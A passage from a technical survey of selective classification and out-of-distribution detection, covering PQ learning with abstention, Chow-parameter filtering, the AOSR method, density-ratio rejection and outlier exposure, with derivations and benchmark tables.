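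### Efficient algorithms for well-behaved training data

The hardness result applies to learners that must work for every training distribution. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) restricts P to standard distributions, such as a multidimensional bell curve or uniformly random yes-or-no features, and leaves Q arbitrary. For several basic classes, it gives the first PQ learners whose running time isn't exponential in a power of d, which now denotes the number of features. For halfspaces, which accept everything on one side of a flat boundary, the time is d^O(log 1/ε) when P is a bell curve and the labels have no noise.

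Their algorithm removes outliers by searching for a low-degree polynomial whose average square is much larger over the accepted test inputs than over the training distribution. If one exists, its square exceeds some threshold on a many times larger share of test inputs than of training inputs. Abstaining wherever the square exceeds that threshold removes much of Q and little of P. The algorithm repeats this until no such polynomial remains.

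The accepted inputs are safe only if polynomials also approximate the true function f well. Goel and colleagues assume *sandwiching*, which means that one low-degree polynomial lies below f at every input, another lies above it, and the average squared gap between them is small under P. For some classes, including DNF formulas, the known polynomials with this property have a high degree, so the algorithm is slow.

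Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, need only a small average gap, without the square. After learning a classifier h from the training data, they choose a factor R > 1 and look for a set of accepted test inputs on which

E_test[h(x) · T(x) · s(x)] ≤ R · E_train[h(x) · T(x)]

for every nonnegative low-degree polynomial T, up to small errors. Here s(x) is 1 if the learner accepts x and 0 otherwise. The same must hold with 1 − h in place of h. These averages, which multiply a polynomial by a classifier's output, are a form of *Chow parameters*.

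The condition carries low training error over to the accepted test inputs. One minus the lower sandwiching polynomial is at least 1 where h outputs 1 and f outputs 0, and it is never negative elsewhere, so its average over the accepted test inputs with h = 1 is at least the probability of this kind of error. By the condition, that average is at most R times the corresponding training average, which exceeds the probability of the same error in training only by the small sandwiching gap. The upper polynomial bounds errors of the opposite kind in the same way. Without label noise, err_Q is then at most about R times the training error of h.

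The filtering loop enforces the condition:

1. Discard test inputs at which some polynomial with a small training average takes an extreme value.
2. For inputs with h = 1 and for those with h = 0, search for a polynomial with a small training average and a large average over the accepted test inputs.
3. If there is none, stop.
4. Otherwise, find a threshold above which the polynomial's absolute value occurs at least R times as often among the test inputs as among the training inputs. Abstain on that region and return to step 2.

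The regions rejected in step 4 together contain at most all of the test inputs, so they contain at most about 1/R of the training inputs. To keep rej_P below a target η, the designer sets R to about 1/η.

A factor is necessary because exact matching is too strict a requirement. If the training inputs are uniform between −1 and 1 and the test inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, no filter that keeps most training inputs can make the test averages equal the training averages. With R = 2, the learner can accept every input.

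The table compares the running times for constant error and rejection rates, where d is the number of features and s is the size of the formula or circuit.

| Class | Training inputs | Best earlier time | Iterative Chow Filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| thresholds of degree-2 polynomials | uniform yes-or-no features | 2^O(d) | polynomial in d |
| thresholds of constant-degree polynomials | bell curve | 2^poly(d) | polynomial in d |
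| functions of a constant number of halfspaces | log-concave | none | polynomial in d |
| DNF formulas | uniform yes-or-no features | d^Õ(√s) | d^O(log² s) |
| circuits of depth t | uniform yes-or-no features | d^(√s · (log s)^O(t)), formulas only | d^((log s)^O(t)) |

An algorithm whose running time is polynomial in d can still be very slow. For thresholds of degree-2 polynomials on Gaussian inputs, the filter uses polynomials of degree about 1/(εη)⁸, ignoring logarithmic factors. With ε = η = 0.1, the degree is about 10¹⁶, and the running time is d raised to a power of about that size. The theorems also require the training inputs to have a well-behaved distribution, and nobody has shown that images of digits do.

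### When no classifier is perfect

The bounds for Rejectron assume that H contains an error-free classifier f. If the training labels are wrong at random, with a probability below ½ that may vary between inputs, Rejectron still works but needs many more examples from P.

Systematic errors do more damage. If the best classifier errs on 1 per cent of training inputs, and those inputs are ten times as common in testing, it errs on 10 per cent of test inputs. The learner can't tell which ones without labels. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if some classifier in H has an error rate of at most ν under both distributions, no learner can guarantee that err_Q and rej_P are both below √(ν/8). For ν = 0.01, this bound is 3.5 per cent.

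Goel and colleagues bound err_Q by a constant times λ/η, plus ε, where λ is the lowest sum of training and test error that any classifier in H achieves. Chandrasekaran and colleagues split λ into the training part λ_train and the test part λ_test, and prove that

err_Q ≤ λ_test + (λ_train + opt)/η + ε,

where opt is the lowest training error in H. Only training errors are now divided by η. If all three error rates are 1 per cent and η is 0.1, the bound is 21 per cent plus ε. Raising η to 0.14 reduces it to about 15 per cent, at the price of more abstentions.

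For OOD detection, this gives a bound even when known and unseen inputs overlap. In the earlier example, half of the known inputs and half of the unseen ones are identical round loops, and the labels are again "known" and "unseen". Accepting the loops causes no training errors and a test error of α/2. No classifier has a lower sum of the two errors, so λ = α/2. At α = 0.2 the bound is 0.1 + ε, close to the lowest α-risk that any classifier can reach. At α = 0.8 it is 0.4 + ε, although rejecting all loops would have an α-risk of only 0.1. The bound is loose there because λ includes the training error at full weight however rare the known classes become, so accepting the loops still gives the lowest sum.

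### How R differs from a density ratio

The factor R plays a role similar to the limit B in ordinary covariate shift, where the test density is at most B times the training density. Both limit how much training errors can grow at test time. But a designer has to assume that B holds, whereas the filter enforces R by abstaining.

| Number | What it limits | Where it applies | What ensures it |
|---|---|---|---|
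| B | test density relative to training density | every input | assumption |
| b | density of the equal ID–OOD mixture relative to μ, from above and below | every input in the support of μ | assumption |
| 1/α | OOD density relative to the test distribution | every input | the definition of α |
| R | averages over accepted test inputs relative to training averages | nonnegative low-degree polynomials, separately for h = 1 and h = 0 | abstention |

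R concerns only averages of polynomials, so it allows some test inputs that a bound on the density ratio would rule out. Suppose the training inputs are uniform between −1 and 1 and all known, h labels everything "known", and every test input is exactly 0. Then no finite B bounds the density ratio. But every nonnegative polynomial of degree 4 or less has a test average at most 2.25 times its training average, so with R = 2.25 the condition holds even if the learner accepts every test input.

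If 0 belongs to an unseen class, all these acceptances are errors. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because low-degree polynomials can't sandwich this f tightly. The lower polynomial must be at most 0 at the input 0 and close to 1 at nearly all other inputs. With degree 4, the average gap is at least 0.44, and reducing it to 0.01 takes a degree of about 300. An unseen class in a narrow gap among the known inputs made learning impossible without test data, and detecting it with polynomials still requires a high degree when test data is available, even in one dimension.

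## Can the rule be run, and can its assumptions be checked?

The learning rule for density-based spaces returns a classifier that makes no training errors and rejects as many of the m reference points as possible. Under 0-1 loss, a single cost expresses the whole rule:

(m + 1) · (number of training errors) + (number of accepted reference points).

If H contains a classifier without training errors, its cost is at most m, while any classifier with a training error has a cost of at least m + 1. Minimising the cost therefore gives the classifier that the rule requires. Finding the minimum is hard. Gradient descent cannot work with counts of errors, so training a neural network requires a smooth loss, under which training errors can trade off against accepted reference points.

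### Weighted reference points

The closest implementation, *auxiliary open-set risk* (AOSR), predates the theorem. Fang and colleagues proposed it in their 2021 paper on open-set learning. AOSR draws m points from an auxiliary distribution U, which plays the role of μ, and estimates r(x), the ID density relative to U. It then trains a network to output "unknown" where r is close to 0.

The theory estimates r by kernel least squares, which looks for the function w that minimises

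(1/m) Σ w(x′)² − (2/n) Σ w(x) + λ‖w‖².

Here x′ runs over the auxiliary points and x over the n training inputs, and the last term penalises rough functions. The average of w over ID inputs equals the average of r · w under U. With unlimited data and no penalty, the objective is therefore the average of (w − r)² under U minus a constant, so the best w is r. This method doesn't require separate estimates of the two densities.

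Each auxiliary point then receives a weight W, which depends on a threshold t and a number β:

- If r ≤ t, W is r + β.
- Between t and 2t, W falls in a straight line from t + β to 0.
- If r ≥ 2t, W is 0.

The network minimises

(1/n) Σ ℓ(h(x), y) + κ · (1/m) Σ W(x′) · ℓ(h(x′), K+1),

where κ sets the overall importance of the auxiliary points.

In the interval example, with length as U, r is 2.5 in the known region and 0 elsewhere. With t = 0.5, β = 0.42 and κ = 1, auxiliary points inside the known region get weight 0 and those outside get 0.42. The training objective is then proportional to the α-risk at α = 0.2 for unseen inputs spread evenly outside the known region. With equal weights, auxiliary points can outweigh training examples even where r is at least 2t, but here they cannot because their weight there is 0.

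### The "almost PAC" guarantee

The looser 2021 definition tolerates an error ε₀, fixed in advance. Given enough training examples, the returned classifier ĥ must satisfy

R_α(ĥ) ≤ min R_α(h) + ε + ε₀

with probability at least 1 − δ. The leftover ε₀ comes from known inputs in thinly populated regions. If losses never exceed c, the theorem's bound includes the term

4(1 − α) · c · β · U(0 < r ≤ 2t).

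Suppose 1 per cent of the ID inputs lie in a strip of size 0.05, so r is 0.2 there. With the same t and β, auxiliary points in the strip have weight 0.62. Per unit of size, accepting the strip adds 0.62 to the loss and rejecting it adds 0.2, so a flexible network rejects it however much data it is trained on. This adds 0.008 to the α-risk at α = 0.2, which is within the 0.067 allowed by the leftover term. Lowering t shrinks the leftover term but increases the factor β/t, which multiplies the error in the estimate of r in the rest of the bound.

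The theorem has its own realizability assumption. H must contain a rule that separates known from unseen inputs without error over the whole input space. For every classifier h in H, H must also contain the classifier that rejects wherever this rule rejects and agrees with h everywhere else. Unlike the 2024 theorem, this one does not require H to contain a classifier that gets every smudged 3 and 5 right, because the known classes may overlap.

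The theorem assumes that r belongs to the function class of a Gaussian kernel, but a function in that class cannot be 0 throughout a region of positive volume unless it is 0 everywhere. With continuous inputs, r therefore cannot meet this assumption if U covers any unseen region. Kernel least squares can still approximate r, but the stated rate of nearly 1/√n does not follow. The assumption can hold when there are finitely many possible inputs.

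The theorem also sets no upper limit on the OOD density and requires only that OOD inputs never occur where U has no probability. Suppose a share s^0.1 of the OOD inputs lies within a distance s of the known region. A classifier that wrongly accepts a strip of width 0.001 around that region then accepts about half of them. Its OOD risk still tends to 0 as the strip narrows, but so slowly that no general rate is possible. The density-ratio bound rules out such cases.

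### AOSR in practice

Kernel least squares is slow on large data sets, so the practical version of AOSR replaces it:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the known classes and use its last hidden layer as features.
2. Draw 3n uniform random points in this feature space.
3. Score the points with an isolation forest, and treat the 10 per cent that look least like known inputs as unseen.
4. Train a network with K + 1 outputs on the features, using the weighted cost.

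| | Theoretical rule | AOSR in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Reference points | draws from a fixed μ | uniform draws in features learned from the training data |
| Training errors | none | traded against accepted reference points |
| Reference points to reject | as many as possible | those with low scores |
| Density-ratio bound b | determines the sample size | never estimated |

The weight κ is nβ/(n′ + 0.0001), where n′ is the number of training examples predicted as "unknown". With n = 1,000 and β = 0.05, κ is about 5 if n′ is 10, and 500,000 if n′ is 0. So κ favors rejection most strongly when no training example is predicted as "unknown", even though the theoretical rule requires this outcome.

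Fang and colleagues first tested AOSR on two crescent-shaped known classes in the plane, with unseen points drawn uniformly from the rest. They report that the error stayed between 0.5/√n and 8/√n as the number of training examples, n, ranged from 100 to 15,000. These limits are too far apart to confirm the 1/√n rate, because a constant error of 6 per cent would also fall between them.

The image tests use macro-F1, which *A Survey on Open-Set Image Recognition* (2023) defines as 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, each averaged over all K + 1 labels. When the known classes are those of CIFAR-10, the label "unknown" therefore counts for one eleventh of each average, even though half of the test images are OOD. A classifier that labelled every known image correctly and spread the OOD images evenly over the known classes would score about 0.61.

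| Known inputs | Unseen inputs | AOSR | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, cropped | 0.798 | 0.840 |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, resized | 0.795 | 0.832 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN scenes, cropped | 0.839 | 0.806 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN scenes, resized | 0.838 | 0.812 |
| MNIST digits | Omniglot letters | 0.825 | 0.850 |
| MNIST digits | digits with added noise | 0.953 | 0.887 |
| MNIST digits | pure noise | 0.953 | 0.859 |
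| six MNIST classes | the other four | 0.850 | 0.837 |
| six SVHN classes | the other four | 0.842 | 0.776 |
| six CIFAR-10 classes | the other four | 0.705 | 0.700 |
| CIFAR+10 | 10 CIFAR-100 classes | 0.773 | 0.776 |
| CIFAR+50 | 50 CIFAR-100 classes | 0.706 | 0.695 |

AOSR had the best score on eight of the twelve tasks, with its clearest gains on noise and SVHN, a collection of house-number images. On the MNIST tests with letters and noise, its average score was 0.910, compared with 0.855 for kernel least squares, the estimator in the theorem. The best β depended on the unseen inputs. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.16 improved the score on letters but lowered it on both kinds of noise, and the training data don't show which kind of input to expect.

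### Comparison with later methods

Later methods are hard to compare with AOSR because most papers report AUC rather than macro-F1. *SphOR* (2025) reports AUCs of 94.5 per cent on the CIFAR-10 split and 97.2 on CIFAR+50 for its own method, against 69.5 and 79.6 for the older method OpenMax. AOSR is not in that table, but its macro-F1 on the CIFAR-10 split was only 0.705, against 0.623 for OpenMax. This suggests that later methods have overtaken AOSR, but the size of the gap is unknown. AUC figures also vary between papers. For the method C2AE on CIFAR-10, the 2023 survey lists 89.5 per cent and the *SphOR* table lists 71.1.

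Some recent gains come from better networks rather than better rejection rules. *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (2026) notes that simple scores remain competitive and networks with higher accuracy on the known classes tend to recognise unseen ones better.

A detector with a high AUC can still make many errors. In *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* (2026), a network trained with ARPL and scored by its largest raw output has an AUC of 96.8 per cent on the CIFAR+1 task. When the threshold is set to accept 1 per cent of inputs from unseen classes, the network correctly classifies only 73.2 per cent of inputs from known classes, so an OOD risk of 0.01 comes with an ID risk of about 0.27.

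### What ID data can test

Training data can reveal some violations of the density-ratio bound. Suppose μ is a large pool of characters, which the designer sorts into 20 cells of size 0.05. Of 2,000 ID examples, 280 fall in each of seven cells, 40 fall in an eighth, and none fall in the other twelve.

The ID density in each full cell is 0.14/0.05 = 2.8, and it cannot exceed 2b, so b is at least 1.4. In the thin cell the density is 0.4. If the known classes fill that cell, the density there must be at least 2/b, so b is at least 5. Allowing for sampling error, this lower limit on b is between about 3.8 and 7.2. The test uses only the average density in each cell, so the density in part of the thin cell could be much lower than its average.

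Empty cells are ambiguous because a cell with 0.15 per cent of the ID inputs would still be empty in about one sample in twenty. Such a cell would require b to be at least 67 if it belonged to the known region, but would be no evidence against b = 5 if it belonged to the unseen region.

The ID sample contains no information about how the unseen inputs are spread. The earlier bound on the OOD risk is qγ + (q/p) · ε, where p is the lowest ID density in the known region and q is the highest OOD density outside it. With p = 0.4 from the thin cell, an ID risk of at most ε = 0.001 and a reference sampling error of γ = 0.002, the classifier wrongly accepts a region of size at most 0.0045.

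| Where the unseen inputs occur | q | Guaranteed OOD risk |
|---|---|---|
| spread evenly over the twelve empty cells | 1.7 | at most 0.0075 |
| spread evenly over one empty cell | 20 | at most 0.09 |
| in a strip of size 0.001 | 1,000 | no guarantee |

All three cases are consistent with the same training sample, so we can't determine from that sample which row applies. Unlabelled test data can help by limiting how large the OOD density could be. If 3 per cent of a week's characters fall in a cell of size 0.05 and at least a tenth of all characters are OOD, the average OOD density in that cell is at most (0.03/0.05)/0.1 = 6. This check needs a lower limit on α, and it applies only while the office's unseen inputs stay the same.

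Underestimating b can make the guarantee much weaker than promised. The 2024 bound of Fang and colleagues on the OOD risk is proportional to 6b² + 2b. Suppose a designer assumes b = 2 and collects enough data to guarantee an OOD risk of at most 0.05. If b is really 3, the same data guarantee only 0.107. At b = 5 the bound is 0.29, and at b = 10 it exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing, though the classifier may still work well.

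The other assumptions also differ in what a designer can check:

| Assumption | What the designer can find out |
|---|---|
| finite Natarajan dimension | follows from the network's architecture, without any data |
| limits on the ID density | ID data can reveal large violations |
| limits on the OOD density | ID data reveal nothing |
| an error-free classifier in H | ID data can refute this but cannot confirm it |

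If no classifier in H fits the training labels perfectly, realizability fails. A perfect fit is only weak evidence for realizability, partly because large networks can fit almost any labels. It also cannot rule out an unseen letter O that looks exactly like a known zero.

### Density ratios without unseen classes

A density ratio can also serve a reject option. Soen, Husain and colleagues (2024), in *Rejection via Learning Density Ratios*, start from a trained model and the data distribution P. They look for an "idealised" distribution Q on which the model's average loss is low, with a penalty λ for moving far from P. The system rejects x if ρ(x), the density of Q relative to P, is at most a threshold t. If Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the distance between P and Q, the solution is

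ρ(x) = e^(−L(x)/λ) / Z,

where L(x) is the model's expected loss at x and Z makes the average of ρ under P equal to 1.

Suppose L is 0.05 for half of the inputs and 0.4 for the other half, and λ is 0.2. Then ρ is about 1.70 for the first half and 0.30 for the second, so a threshold of 0.5 rejects the second half. Since ρ falls as L rises, this is the same as rejecting whenever L is at least 0.295. With 0-1 loss and exact class probabilities, this means accepting a label only if its probability exceeds 0.705, which is Chow's rule.

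The reference distribution here is P itself, so ρ is undefined for inputs outside the training distribution. Applied to such inputs anyway, using the model's own probabilities, the formula would accept a clear 7 that the model confidently labels "1", just as Chow's rule does.

To detect unseen classes, the ratio has to compare known inputs with possible unseen ones. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) argues that several successful density-based detectors do this and differ mainly in how they construct the set of possible unseen inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Class Ratio Estimation* (2022) shows how to estimate such ratios without training a generative model for either set.

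*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) shows why the ID density alone may not be enough, using an example in which ID inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and OOD inputs follow the same curve centred on 2. Ranking by the exact ID density flags −3 as strongly as 3, although −3 is far more likely to be ID. This ranking has an AUC of about 0.86, while ranking by the density ratio gives 0.92.

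### Real outliers as reference points

Real images from other classes can also serve as reference points. The usual method, *outlier exposure*, adds a second term to the training loss. *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) writes this term as λ times the average loss on outliers. A common version trains the network to give all known classes equal probability on outliers. A network with a reject class can instead learn to label outliers "unknown".

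If the outlier set contains no known inputs, the bound on the OOD risk reduces to qγ, where q is now the maximum ratio of the density of unseen inputs to the density of outliers. The bound then depends on how well the outliers cover the kinds of input that appear later. *AP-OOD* (2026) describes outlier sets as stand-ins for the real OOD data, and notes that large, diverse sets may not exist for a less widely spoken language or for the sounds of defective machines.

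Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of "unknown". It rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but was poor at rejecting hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. In another test, with CIFAR-10 as the known data, outlier exposure improved detection on most collections of unseen classes but not on MNIST digits. It also reduced accuracy on altered images of the known classes by more than 10 per cent.

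The source of the outliers can matter a lot for medical images. In *RODEO* (2025), training with a fixed set of ImageNet outliers gives a detection score of 87.3 when CIFAR-10 is the known data, but only 61.8 when head CT scans are. Training with outliers adapted to the known data gives 87.4 for CIFAR-10 and 87.3 for the CT scans. But on MVTec, a collection of industrial product images, the adapted outliers give a lower score (61.5) than the ImageNet outliers (64.6).

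A detector can also recognise kinds of outlier that it was not trained on. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) inserts synthetic objects from 90 classes into street scenes, and 20 of these classes also occur in the test sets. Removing those 20 classes lowers one detector's performance by at most 1.5 percentage points, although another loses 4.1 points on one benchmark. The theoretical bound gives no guarantee for objects missing from the reference set, but a network may reject them because they resemble the outliers that remain.

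Even outliers from the same source as the known data may not be enough. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses 100 ImageNet classes as known data and 800 others as outliers. At a threshold that accepts 95 per cent of ID inputs, ordinary outlier exposure accepts 69 per cent of OOD inputs and the paper's method 64 per cent.

Many detectors that train without outliers still depend on them for tuning. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) notes that in OpenOOD, a standard benchmark, some methods set crucial parameters on a validation set that includes OOD samples. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, show that changing this set can reverse the ranking of detectors.

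They propose using the known classes instead. For CIFAR-10, their method hides between one and five classes, trains the network on the rest and tunes the detector to recognise the hidden ones. It repeats this with different random choices and averages the results. The final detector runs on a network trained on all the classes.

The table gives the AUC in per cent for three detectors with CIFAR-100 as the known data and MNIST digits as the unseen inputs.

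| Detector | Tuned parameters | Tuned on random noise | Tuned on slightly altered known images | Tuned on hidden classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KNN | 1 | 83.0 | 83.0 | 82.6 |
| VRA | 3 | 57.2 | 73.3 | 76.9 |
| PLF | 7 | 51.8 | 76.6 | 78.7 |

The detectors with more parameters depend much more on the tuning set, and hidden classes are not always the best set to use. With ImageNet-1K as the known data and textures as the unseen inputs, PLF scored 95.4 per cent on one network when tuned on noise and 90.3 per cent when tuned on hidden classes. Hiding a known class lets a designer test the whole procedure on inputs that are new to the network, but it cannot show how densely the truly unseen inputs will cluster.
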